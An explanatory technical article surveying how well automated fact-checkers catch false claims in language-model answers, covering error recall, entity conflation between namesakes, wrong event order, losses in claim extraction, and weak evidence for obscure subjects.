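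You can't tell from F1 alone how many errors a judge missed. A score of 80 can mean that the judge caught two thirds of the errors and every flag was right, or that it caught all of them and a third of its flags were wrong. Since *P* cannot exceed 1, recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), which gives the last column of the table. True recall is probably higher than this minimum. If most of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes were misses, its recall was between this minimum and its F1, which is 78 to 88 per cent on InstructGPT's biographies and 67 to 80 per cent on ChatGPT's. On PerplexityAI's biographies, its estimated score almost matched the human one, so misses and false alarms were probably about equal and recall was probably near 66 per cent.

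### Recall on false claims

Precision and recall describe how well a checker identifies one class of claims, and papers report them for different classes. Chern and colleagues calculated FacTool's scores for true claims, so its recall of 85 per cent with GPT-4 means that it accepted 85 per cent of the true claims, not that it caught 85 per cent of the errors.

The published counts make it possible to work out error recall. The test on general factual questions had 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers, 177 true and 56 false. With GPT-4, FacTool accepted 151 of the true claims. Its precision of 93.2 per cent means that it accepted 162 claims in total, so 11 of them were false. It therefore flagged the other 45 false claims, an error recall of 80 per cent. The same calculation for the other checkers gives:

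| Checker | False claims flagged, of 56 | True claims flagged, of 177 | Published F1 (for true claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT from memory | 16 (29%) | 17 (10%) | 84.9 |
| FacTool with ChatGPT | 43 (77%) | 47 (27%) | 81.3 |
| GPT-4 from memory | 34 (61%) | 25 (14%) | 86.6 |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 45 (80%) | 26 (15%) | 89.1 |

The team tried two prompts for checking from memory, and the table shows the one with the higher F1 for each model. ChatGPT's published F1 was higher without search, even though it caught 43 errors with search and only 16 without. Searching added fewer catches for GPT-4, which already caught 34 errors from memory. These rates are imprecise because there were only 56 false claims. The 95 per cent confidence interval for FacTool with GPT-4 runs from about 68 to 89 per cent.

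False alarms add up over a whole answer. FacTool with GPT-4 flagged at least one claim in 25 of the 27 answers that contained an error, but also in 9 of the 23 answers that contained none. Someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer would often get a needless warning.

Recall was much higher when a tool could check a claim mechanically. FacTool flagged all 153 false citations in a set of literature reviews, but it also flagged 3 to 5 of the 33 correct ones. ChatGPT, working from memory with worked examples in its prompt, caught only 13 false citations. In mathematics, FacTool with GPT-4 flagged all 38 wrong calculations but only 33 of the 53 wrong solutions, because a solution can be wrong even if every calculation in it is right.

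*OpenFactCheck* (2024), a toolkit for building and comparing checkers, calculates precision, recall and F1 separately for true and false claims, so it is clear which class each score describes. It uses four sets of human-labelled answers, including FacTool's. It scores only the final verdict, so readers can't tell from the results which step of a pipeline failed.

*Factcheck-Bench* also reports the two classes separately. Its comparison includes judges from earlier pipelines, the commercial service Perplexity.ai, and the team's own checker, Factcheck-GPT, which combines Google searches with GPT-4.

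| Checker and knowledge source | Error recall | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge, Wikipedia | 56% | 26% | 34% |
| Llama judge, web | 56% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 judge, Wikipedia | 60% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 judge, web | 62% | 26% | 37% |
| Perplexity.ai, web | 76% | 27% | 40% |
| Factcheck-GPT, web | 80% | 29% | 52% |

Switching from Wikipedia to the web hardly changed how many errors the Llama and GPT-3.5 judges caught. It mainly reduced false alarms, presumably because the web supports many true claims that Wikipedia does not mention. Even so, every checker except Factcheck-GPT flagged more true claims than false ones. If 19 of 100 claims were false, a checker with Perplexity.ai's rates would flag about 14 of them, along with about 22 true claims.

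Factcheck-GPT's advantage in the last column may come from a higher share of false claims in its test. Its published precision and recall are consistent only if about 28 per cent of the claims were false, compared with about 19 per cent for the other checkers. At 19 per cent, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 39 per cent of its flags would be right, almost the same as for Perplexity.ai. Its recall of 80 per cent does not depend on the share of false claims in this way.

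### Later tests

More recent models are not clearly better. EAVer, from September 2026, caught about 64 per cent of false claims. The test sets differ from the 2023 ones, and later answers may contain subtler errors, so this does not show that checkers have become worse.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-search, a commercial model with built-in web search, to label claims from small models' answers as true, false or unverifiable. They then checked a sample by hand. The model's "true" labels were right about 90 per cent of the time, but its other labels were right only about 40 per cent of the time.

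These figures allow a rough estimate of recall. GPT-4o-search marked 359 of 1,782 claims from one model as false or unverifiable, or about 20 in every 100. About 8 of those 20 flags would be right, and about 8 of the 80 claims marked as true would be wrong, so it would have caught about half of the 16 false or unverifiable claims. The estimate comes from a sample of 100 claims, and two human annotators disagreed on 13 per cent of them, so the true figure could be well above or below half. The team reviewed every claim that GPT-4o-search had flagged, which raised the accuracy of the labels from 78 to 91 per cent. This review corrected the false alarms but could not recover errors that GPT-4o-search had marked as true.

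FaStfact-Bench, the set of 400 answers on which Wan and colleagues counted tokens, also has human labels. These suggest that several older pipelines are far too lenient. The answers came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The score based on human annotation was 0.792, close to FaStfact's 0.780. The other pipelines gave higher scores, with VeriScore at 0.899, a version of FActScore with Google search at 0.919, SAFE at 0.960 and FacTool at 0.987.

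The score combines precision, the share of claims marked as supported, with a measure based on the number of claims. A combined score of 0.987 requires a precision of at least 0.97, so FacTool must have marked at least 97 per cent of its claims as supported, whereas annotators found support for about 80 per cent of theirs. In its own 2023 test, FacTool had flagged 30 to 39 per cent of claims.

An overestimate like this suggests that a pipeline is missing errors, but it does not prove that the judge accepted them as true. The pipeline may not have extracted the false statements, or may have repeated true ones often enough to outnumber them. FacTool's claim count also differed from the human count by an average of nine per answer. The formula should have penalised this gap heavily, so the high score is hard to explain unless the team scored FacTool against its own count.

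The annotators created the reference labels by correcting FaStfact's output. Any label they left unchanged counts as agreement with FaStfact, which gives the team's own system an advantage over the other pipelines.

FaStfact's overall score is close to the human-based score because its errors on different kinds of question cancel out. It scored the other four kinds 0.025 to 0.115 too low, but it scored biographies too high, at 0.677 compared with the human-based 0.522. Biographies also had the highest share of unsupported claims. Annotators found about 3.6 unsupported claims per biography, and FaStfact's count was off by 2.3 on average.

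### A simple formula for error recall

A false claim has to get through several steps before a user sees a flag. The following model does not come from any of these papers, but it helps to compare their results:

error recall = *e*[*rj* + (1 − *r*)*d*]

- *e* is the chance that the error survives extraction, so that the claim sent for checking is still false.
- *r* is the chance that the search then retrieves decisive evidence against the claim.
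- *j* is the chance that the judge reads this evidence correctly and flags the claim.
- *d* is the chance that the judge flags the claim when the search has found no decisive evidence.

With invented values of 0.9 for *e*, 0.7 for *r*, 0.9 for *j* and 0.4 for *d*, error recall is 0.9 × (0.63 + 0.12), or about 68 per cent. Recall would fall to 57 per cent if the judge passed every claim that lacked decisive evidence, and rise to 84 per cent if it flagged them all.

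Flagging every claim without evidence also flags many true claims, because searches often fail to find support for them. Suppose that the search finds support for 80 per cent of true claims and the judge reads it correctly 95 per cent of the time. The false-alarm rate is then 12 per cent with *d* at 0.4 and 24 per cent with *d* at 1. FacTool's citation check flags every claim without evidence, counting any title missing from Google Scholar as false. This suits citations because Google Scholar lists most real papers, but few other kinds of fact have such a complete index.

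The measured recall figures do not count errors lost during extraction. Min and colleagues and *Factcheck-Bench* gave the judges claims that humans had prepared. Chern and colleagues extracted claims with ChatGPT but labelled only those claims, so an error that ChatGPT left out could not count as a miss. All three tests in effect set *e* in the formula to 1. On FaStfact-Bench, annotators had to add an average of 2.2 claims per answer to FaStfact's lists, about 12 per cent of the final total. If the extractor misses false statements as often as true ones, a pipeline that uses it and has 80 per cent recall on extracted claims would catch only about 70 per cent of the errors in an answer.

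A pipeline can reach high recall without good searches. In *Factcheck-Bench*, human annotators could not settle 76 of the 159 false claims from the evidence that an automatic search had collected, which would put *r* at about 0.52. If Factcheck-GPT worked from similar evidence, it would have needed to flag at least 58 per cent of those 76 claims to reach a recall of 80 per cent, even if it caught all the other false claims. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that Factcheck-GPT relies on the model's own knowledge when it finds no outside evidence, so some of its recall may come from GPT-4's existing knowledge of the facts ChatGPT got wrong.

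### Recall on confident errors

This matters most for confident errors. Without evidence, a judge can rely only on what it learned, so if it learned the same error, it will pass the claim, and *d* in the formula falls towards zero. FaStfact skips the search when the model is confident, which also sets *r* to zero for those claims. Recall on confident errors could therefore be much lower than recall on all errors, even with the same search engine and judge.

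None of the tests above reports recall on confident errors separately, but FacTool's results allow an indirect estimate because ChatGPT both wrote the answers and checked them from memory. ChatGPT accepted 40 of its own 56 false claims, while FacTool with ChatGPT missed 13 of the 56. FacTool therefore caught at least 27 of the 40 accepted claims (68 per cent), even if all 13 misses were among them. However, accepting a claim once is a weaker sign of confidence than repeating it in every sample, and ChatGPT might have made different claims in some of these cases if it had answered the questions again.

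Such an error can go undetected even after a search. Min and colleagues examined a biography that described the architect Samuel Oboh as Nigerian, which Wikipedia does not support. The claim passed both the repeated-sampling check and the small judge, even though the judge was given passages from Wikipedia. The researchers attributed this to a strong association between the name and the nationality. Only FActScore's optional second check, which uses word probabilities, flagged the error, based on a passage that called Oboh a Canadian architect.

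A direct test of recall on confident errors could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose people who range from famous to obscure. Min and colleagues sorted people into five bands by their mentions in Wikipedia or their page views, whichever was higher, from under 100 to over 100,000.
2. A model writes a biography of each person. Annotators mark every false statement in the full text, including statements that a pipeline might fail to extract.
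3. For each false statement, the researchers ask the model the corresponding question 20 more times. If all 20 answers repeat the error, they count it as stable. They do the same for a sample of the true statements.
4. They run the checker on the original biography, without correcting its list of claims.
5. For each band, they report error recall on stable and unstable errors separately, and the false-alarm rate on stable true statements.

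The last step needs true statements because a checker could show excellent recall on stable errors just by flagging nearly everything about obscure people when it finds no evidence. The number of repeats also matters because Julka found that some errors that look stable in five samples vary in twenty.

The researchers should also repeat the test with the search switched off and with judges from different model families. If recall on stable errors hardly changed without the search, the judge would be catching most of them from what it learned in training. If recall fell sharply when the same model wrote and judged the answers, the likely reason would be that it makes the same errors in both roles.

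The test would need about 1,000 stable errors, 200 in each of five bands, to give a margin of about 6 percentage points either way in each band if recall were around 70 per cent. A smaller first version may be possible with the data Min and colleagues collected for their 2023 tests, which include human labels, repeated samples from two models, search-based verdicts and a popularity band for each person. Comparing the search-based verdicts on false claims that passed the sampling check with those on false claims that failed it would give a first estimate, though only for models from that period.

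## How can a false statement pass when each of its parts is true?

Some errors disappear before the search begins, because none of the claims on the checker's list is false. Suppose there were two Marit Solvangs, the glaciologist and a politician from Tromsø, and a chatbot writes:

> Marit Solvang was a Norwegian glaciologist, born in Bergen in 1921. She led the first survey of the Gråtind glacier in 1953, sat in the Norwegian parliament from 1969 to 1977, and died in Tromsø in 1998.

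A pipeline splits this into eight claims, replaces "she" with the name, and searches for each one:

| Claim | Whose page supports it |
|---|---|
| Marit Solvang was Norwegian. | Both |
| Marit Solvang was a glaciologist. | The glaciologist's |
| Marit Solvang was born in Bergen. | The glaciologist's |
| Marit Solvang was born in 1921. | The glaciologist's |
| Marit Solvang led the first survey of the Gråtind glacier in 1953. | The glaciologist's |
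| Marit Solvang sat in the Norwegian parliament from 1969 to 1977. | The politician's |
| Marit Solvang died in Tromsø. | The politician's |
| Marit Solvang died in 1998. | The politician's |

Every claim has a supporting page, so factual precision is 100 per cent, but the woman described never existed. The answer wrongly implies that the glaciologist and the politician were the same person. This implication isn't explicit in any sentence, so the pipeline never extracts it as a claim. In the formula for error recall, *e* is zero for this error, so a better search engine or judge would not catch it.

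Entity conflation means attributing one entity's facts to another. The original FActScore would probably catch this case because it opens only one person's article. Checkers that search all of Wikipedia or the web can also find the politician's page. Replacing "she" with the name usually helps a search, but here it makes the claim about parliament match that page.

### Biographies that merge namesakes

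Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tested how often models merge people in this way. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model wrote a biography using only those passages. The passages kept their article titles, such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", which gave the models some help telling people apart.

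Language models often mixed up facts about people who shared a name. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, which combines the swimmer's birth year with the death year of a namesake from American football. Another biography began with the explorer John Hemming but gave him a school and a physics degree that belonged to two other John Hemmings. Wikipedia supported all the claims in that biography, but only 71 per cent of them were true of one man.

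Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, changes how the checker uses the evidence:

1. A model splits the biography into atomic claims.
2. It puts claims in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same person.
3. For each group, the checker finds the Wikipedia article that fits best.
4. The judge checks every claim in the group against that article alone.

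If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the groups, *C*ᵢ is the article chosen for group *i*, and |*A*| is the total number of claims, then

D-FActScore = (1 / |*A*|) × Σᵢ Σ 𝟙[*C*ᵢ supports *a*]

where the inner sum runs over the claims *a* in group *i*. The Solvang biography forms one group. The glaciologist's article fits it best and supports five of the eight claims, so the score falls from 100 to 63 per cent. If the chatbot had written about two women and made clear which was which, there would be two groups and the score would stay at 100.

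Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate but mixed up the people. Model size made little difference in an automatic run on all 500 names, where a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 86.4 per cent and the smaller one scored 86.0.

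The automatic version of D-FActScore is more lenient than the human one. On the Llama biographies in the table, annotators found about 22 unsupported claims in every 100, and the automatic version flagged about 14. If every flag was right, it caught 63 per cent of the unsupported claims, and otherwise it caught fewer. The same calculation gives a maximum of 68 per cent for Tulu and 47 per cent for ChatGPT. Automatic FActScore flagged only about 5 in every 100 Llama claims, so it caught at most 22 per cent of the unsupported ones. Grouping therefore helps a lot, but the automatic version still misses at least 32 per cent of the errors.

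Chiang and Lee did not measure how certain the models were, but there are reasons to expect models to be confident when they conflate two people. If a model is given passages about both women together, every new sample starts from the same mixture, as in Julka's Osireion example. A model answering from memory has learned both sets of facts under the same name, so it may produce either set easily. Methods that estimate uncertainty claim by claim may also flag little, because each claim is true of somebody.

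D-FActScore also needs a knowledge source that is already sorted by person, as Wikipedia is. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out whether, say, a LinkedIn profile and a list of academic papers belong to the same person. This is especially hard when little has been written about that person.

### True events in a false order

Grouping claims by person does not help when the error is in how the claims are connected. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but one does not explain the other. Chiang and Lee did not test errors of this kind.

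Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested a related error, in which the events are true but their order is wrong. In one of their examples, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence. Their test set, MontageLie, contains 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes, each with four false versions. They made the false versions in three steps:

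1. GPT-4o-mini split the correct summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini rebuilt the story one event at a time, with the instruction that each new event happened after the earlier ones.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. *n* events make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five events make ten. Swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of those ten pairs, which gives a shuffle of 0.1, within the hardest of the four levels (0.05 to 0.15). People who reviewed 200 of the false versions agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 96 per cent of them at every level.

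The checkers received the original text as evidence, so they did not have to search for sources. The table shows how well they separated correct summaries from false ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Checker | What it checks | Most shuffled | Least shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore, a small trained judge | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
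| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims and the order of events | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than chance. The same model did better when it read the whole summary, though it still made many mistakes.

DoveScore is the team's remedy. It separates events from lasting facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives, and compares the lists. The score is

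DoveScore = α × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − α) × *S*_d

where *S*ₑ is the share of events that are correct, *S*_d is the share of lasting facts that are correct, and α is the share of all claims that describe events. *S*ₒ is 1 minus the shuffle between the two lists. If a summary has five correct events and no other facts, swapping two neighbours lowers its score from 1 to 0.9.

This is much better than FActScore but only 0.01 better than having GPT-4o-mini read the whole text, and slightly worse on the least shuffled stories. A checker could get most of the benefit by reading the full answer once in addition to checking each claim. The results may not hold in other settings, since the stories are mostly fiction, a model wrote the false versions, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. Outside a test like this, a checker would also need evidence about the order, which may not appear in any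 single passage.

### Other losses in splitting

Splitting can also remove the conditions attached to a claim. An answer about gold said that the price could fall by 20 to 50 per cent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition, which made the claim much broader. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model answers. About 13 per cent were incomplete. Half of these lacked a condition, 38 per cent had an ambiguous subject, and 6 per cent made a comparison without saying what they were comparing. Each answer also lost an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition between statements.

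Another kind of error occurs when an extractor misreads what a pronoun or a phrase such as "these technologies" refers to. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reports an example from a study of 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. In one answer, "these technologies" referred to digital health tools such as remote monitoring, but an extractor applied the phrase to the whole list before it and produced the claim that brain mapping and smart pills, among others, could make healthcare more affordable.

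Resolving a pronoun wrongly can also turn a false statement into a true one. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Solvang's student Kari Moen joined the survey. She later taught at the University of Oslo." Most readers would take "she" to be Moen, who in this example never taught there. If the rewriting model changes the second sentence to "Marit Solvang later taught at the University of Oslo", the judge will correctly mark the rewritten sentence as supported, and the user won't learn that the answer was wrong about Moen.

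The extractor leaves some details out of the list of claims. From a sentence about the 50 stars and 13 stripes on the American flag, it might take only the claim that the flag has numerous stars and stripes. That claim would still be true if the answer had given 60 stars. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model break each sentence into pieces of information and check how many of the verifiable pieces appeared in the extracted claims. VeriScore's extractor covered 56 per cent and SAFE's covered 87 per cent. But SAFE also kept more of the unverifiable pieces, correctly leaving out only 26 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for VeriScore.

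Extractors also produce trivial claims, which raise the score without making the answer more accurate. If an answer yields seven claims and one is false, its factual precision is 86 per cent. Adding "Marit Solvang existed", "Gråtind is a glacier" and "There was a survey" raises it to 90 per cent. The checker still flags the same false claim, so error recall does not change. Metropolitansky and Larson show that splitting has no natural stopping point, using a sentence on plastic bag bans that could eventually yield "California exists."

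Annotators often disagree with a model about the right size for a claim. When Min and colleagues had annotators revise machine-made atomic claims, the annotators split 18 per cent and merged 34 per cent. Similarly, in *Factcheck-Bench*, ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.

These losses are more serious in some kinds of text than in others. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers to veterinary questions, found splitting errors in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor. Correcting them changed the affected passages' scores by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006. But a checker can still miss an error even when correcting the splits barely changes the average score.

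### How much context a claim needs

Adding context to each claim can keep a false statement from passing, but too much context can cause true claims to be rejected. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, it matches evidence about someone else. Calling her "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" exposes the error. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF goes too far, because a strict judge would then reject a true claim about her if the page supporting it mentioned neither detail.

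They call a claim molecular if it identifies its subject and circumstances without the surrounding text and adds as little as possible to do so. Among the versions that identify these without the surrounding text, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support.

To produce such claims, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the main subject and judges from its training whether several people share that name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth, and adds that detail to the claim, using the original answer as context.

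Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies, with AlignScore as the judge. Their published results give these rates, with the false-alarm rates recalculated from their breakdown of errors:

| Version of the claim | Average length | Error recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim, unchanged | 7.6 words | 22% | 2% |
| Rewritten with SAFE's instructions | 9.9 words | 32% | 3% |
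| Rewritten with a simple instruction to add context | 15.6 words | 34% | 5% |
| Molecular claim | 15.0 words | 39% | 6% |

Adding context clearly helps, but about six in ten errors still pass even with molecular claims. The set contained only about 116 unsupported claims, so using molecular claims caught about six more errors than using the simple instruction. The researchers examined 25 claims by hand and judged that 52 per cent of the molecular versions had the right amount of context, compared with 24 per cent of SAFE's and 16 per cent of the simple ones.

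The method's first step is a weakness because it relies on the model's memory. If GPT-4 Turbo was not trained on text about the second Marit Solvang, it may not detect the ambiguity and so add nothing. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the model also has to choose an interpretation even when the text doesn't show which one is correct.

### Leaving out what nobody can interpret

Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, Claimify, can decline to interpret a sentence. It works in three stages:

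1. A model removes material that no evidence could settle, such as advice and opinion.
2. It looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning, and asks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation in context. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence.
3. It splits the remaining sentences into claims, with added context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

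Claimify dropped a sentence that cited CNN on solar power and said that solar could dominate the American grid "as early as 10 years from now". Nothing in the answer showed which year "now" was, or whether the forecast came from CNN or from the chatbot. The sentence also said that solar power emits no greenhouse gas, which is clear enough to check, but Claimify drops the whole sentence when it can't resolve an ambiguity in any part of it. It can therefore miss false claims that it could have checked. This may still be safer than checking a claim that the answer never made, provided that the tool tells the user which sentences it skipped.

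Claimify covered 88 per cent of the verifiable pieces of information, about the same as SAFE, and correctly left out 89 per cent of the unverifiable ones. But the coverage test excluded the sentences that Claimify had classed as too ambiguous, so it did not count any information lost from them.

To test whether claims carried enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson paired each claim with a version that included as much context as possible, searched for evidence on each version separately, and compared the verdicts. With Google, between 6.5 and 7.4 per cent of claims passed in the shorter form but failed in the fuller one. Claimify had the lowest rate, though the four extractors hardly differed. Some of these claims are errors that the missing context had hidden. Others are probably true claims that failed because the evidence did not mention an added detail.

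In a further 8 to 10 per cent of cases, both versions passed but the evidence for the shorter claim did not support the fuller one. An invented example is the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The verdict would be correct, but a user who followed the link would find evidence about the wrong man.

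### Restoring missing links

*VeriFact* adds a repair step after SAFE's extraction. Three models check for incomplete claims and for links of time, cause or condition that were lost in extraction. Flagging a problem when any of the three finds one catches 89 per cent of the incomplete claims and 85 per cent of the missing links that annotators had identified. A model then completes the faulty claims and writes new ones for the missing links. For the gold example, it would restore the condition about jewellery, and for Amy and Mike it could add a claim about which event came first.

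Liu and colleagues tested this on answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them. The share of incomplete claims fell from 57 to 23 per cent, and the number of missing links per answer fell from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o counted these faults with the same instructions it had used as one of the three models looking for them, so the figures probably overstate *VeriFact*'s improvement. Coverage of claims that people had written rose from 78 to 87 per cent. This comparison is less circular, although GPT-4o judged the matches there too.

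VERIFY, an older checker built by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, lost even fewer links, at 0.51 per answer. It extracts fewer and longer claims, so splitting answers less can avoid some of the damage that *VeriFact* repairs.

When annotators completed the faulty claims by hand, an automatic judge's verdict changed on 24.9 per cent of them. Far fewer claims were rated as supported, and more were rated as contradicted. If about 13 per cent of ordinary claims are incomplete and the verdict would change on a quarter of those, the problem affects roughly 3 claims in every 100. SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer in the annotation study, so this is about one claim in a typical answer.

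This rewriting takes a lot of computation. Claimify generates up to seven outputs per sentence because it runs each of its first two stages three times and continues only if at least two of the three runs agree that it should. Liu and colleagues warn that *VeriFact* may be too slow and costly for real-time use.

### Rewriting can hide the error

The rewriting model may also correct an error before the judge sees it. If the chatbot dates Solvang's survey to 1958, the rewriting model may put the correct date, 1953, in the claim. The judge would then approve a date that the answer does not contain. A model can make this correction only if it has learned the right answer, so the errors missed this way would often have been easy to catch.

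Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often extracted claims follow from the answer and its question. The claims did so 99 per cent of the time for Claimify and VeriScore, 97 per cent for SAFE, and 89 per cent for DnD, a method that splits and rewrites in one step. In a sample checked by hand, the usual causes of failure were outside knowledge and faulty inference. One extracted claim said "NASA's Curiosity rover" when the answer had not mentioned NASA. That addition is true and harmless, but an extractor that uses outside knowledge could also replace a wrong name with the right one. The test did not count how many false statements became true during extraction.

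A pipeline can guard against this by checking that each rewritten claim follows from the original answer, and redoing the rewrite if it doesn't. This adds at least one model call per claim. The check must be based on the answer alone, because a judge that also uses its own knowledge might accept the corrected date.

### When splitting lowers accuracy

Since splitting loses information and takes more work, a checker might do better to judge longer claims whole. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines this question, and Metropolitansky and Larson cite it as evidence that more atomic claims do not consistently improve fact-checking. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites it on the harm excessive splitting can do, and therefore limits how far a claim may be split.

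*MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking claims whole with splitting them into parts, typically two to four per claim, on several sets of claims. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller specialised judges. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

Part of the explanation may be that small mistakes add up. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim only if every part passes. If a judge accepts each true part 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true claim with four parts only 81 per cent of the time. Splitting claims into parts has to catch enough extra errors to make up for the true claims it wrongly rejects.

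*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into parts helped only when each part came with evidence chosen for that part. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting brought no improvement on two of the test sets and could lower accuracy. This favours pipelines such as SAFE, which search separately for each claim, but only if those searches find the right passages.

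Checking a claim without splitting it can also let errors through. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that judges tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, a judge may accept "Marit Solvang led the first survey of the Gråtind glacier in 1958" because a page confirms that she led the survey, even if the page doesn't confirm the date.

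The best claim size also depends on the judge. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that one small Llama judge with retrieved passages was most certain of its verdicts when each claim contained two facts, which is larger than the claims FActScore aims for. They therefore trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. This raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing ways of splitting.

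The program learns from the judge's certainty, measured as the gap between the probabilities the judge gives to "True" and "False". In the team's tests, certainty and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88. But training on certainty rewards a split for making the judge surer, equally whether the verdict is right or wrong, which is a particular concern for confident errors. Lu and colleagues also built their longer claims by merging atomic ones, and counted a merged claim as true whenever all its parts were true. By that rule, the biography that merges the two Solvangs would count as true.

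## What happens when little has been written about the subject?

Even when extraction preserves a claim's meaning, the checker needs evidence to test it. A search on an obscure subject may find only one short page, or nothing. Models also make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so the checker often has little evidence where errors are most common.

### Errors rise as subjects become rarer

In their 2023 data, Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 80 per cent of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people and 16 per cent of its claims about the most obscure. The supported share also fell, by half, for PerplexityAI, which searches before answering, so searching did not close the gap.

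Newer models do better, but the pattern remains. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked GPT-5 and two small models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and sorted these by how often people read their Wikipedia articles. A version of FActScore with a small Llama judge then checked the answers, first against the subject's own article and then against a larger set that included Wikipedia search results. The table shows the share of GPT-5's claims that it marked as supported:

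| Subject | Most-read, own article | Most-read, with search results | Least-read, own article | Least-read, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 66% | 50% | 53% |
| Disasters | 88% | 76% | 63% | 62% |
| Car models | 77% | 67% | 63% | 59% |

Part of the drop for rare subjects could come from the checker, because short articles leave more true claims without support. Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths each model stated with those in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) rose from 51 km for the most-read rivers to 99 km for the least-read, even though the least-read rivers are generally shorter. For the two small models, it rose from about 85 km to between 220 and 260 km. This suggests that the models do make larger mistakes about obscure rivers, although Wikidata has errors of its own, such as listing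 the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia gave 156 miles.

For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,917 names from real conversations between users and chatbots, including those of a driving school and a dentistry podcast. They collected up to ten web pages for each name through Google, and for 52 per cent of the names none of those pages came from Wikipedia. They then asked 15 models about each name and checked the answers with FActScore's method.

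All eight models in the comparison scored lower on subjects without a Wikipedia page, including two that searched the web before answering. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it had support, and a refusal counted as a failure, so some of the drop may come from models that sensibly declined to answer. However, the largest drops were for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which rarely declined.

When Zhao and colleagues reviewed the claims the checker had flagged for 50 subjects, they found that 19 to 27 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model. For GPT-4o and Llama, more of these false alarms happened because the search missed the relevant text than because the judge misread it.

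The most obscure subjects are missing from all these tests. Min and colleagues chose only people with Wikipedia articles, and Zhao and colleagues dropped names for which they found no usable web page. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers. Of these, 40,914 have an English Wikipedia article, and only 17,783 have one that editors don't class as a stub. Braslavski and colleagues drew their rivers from those 17,783, about 4 per cent of the total, because a stub gave them too little to check against.

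### Confident errors about obscure subjects

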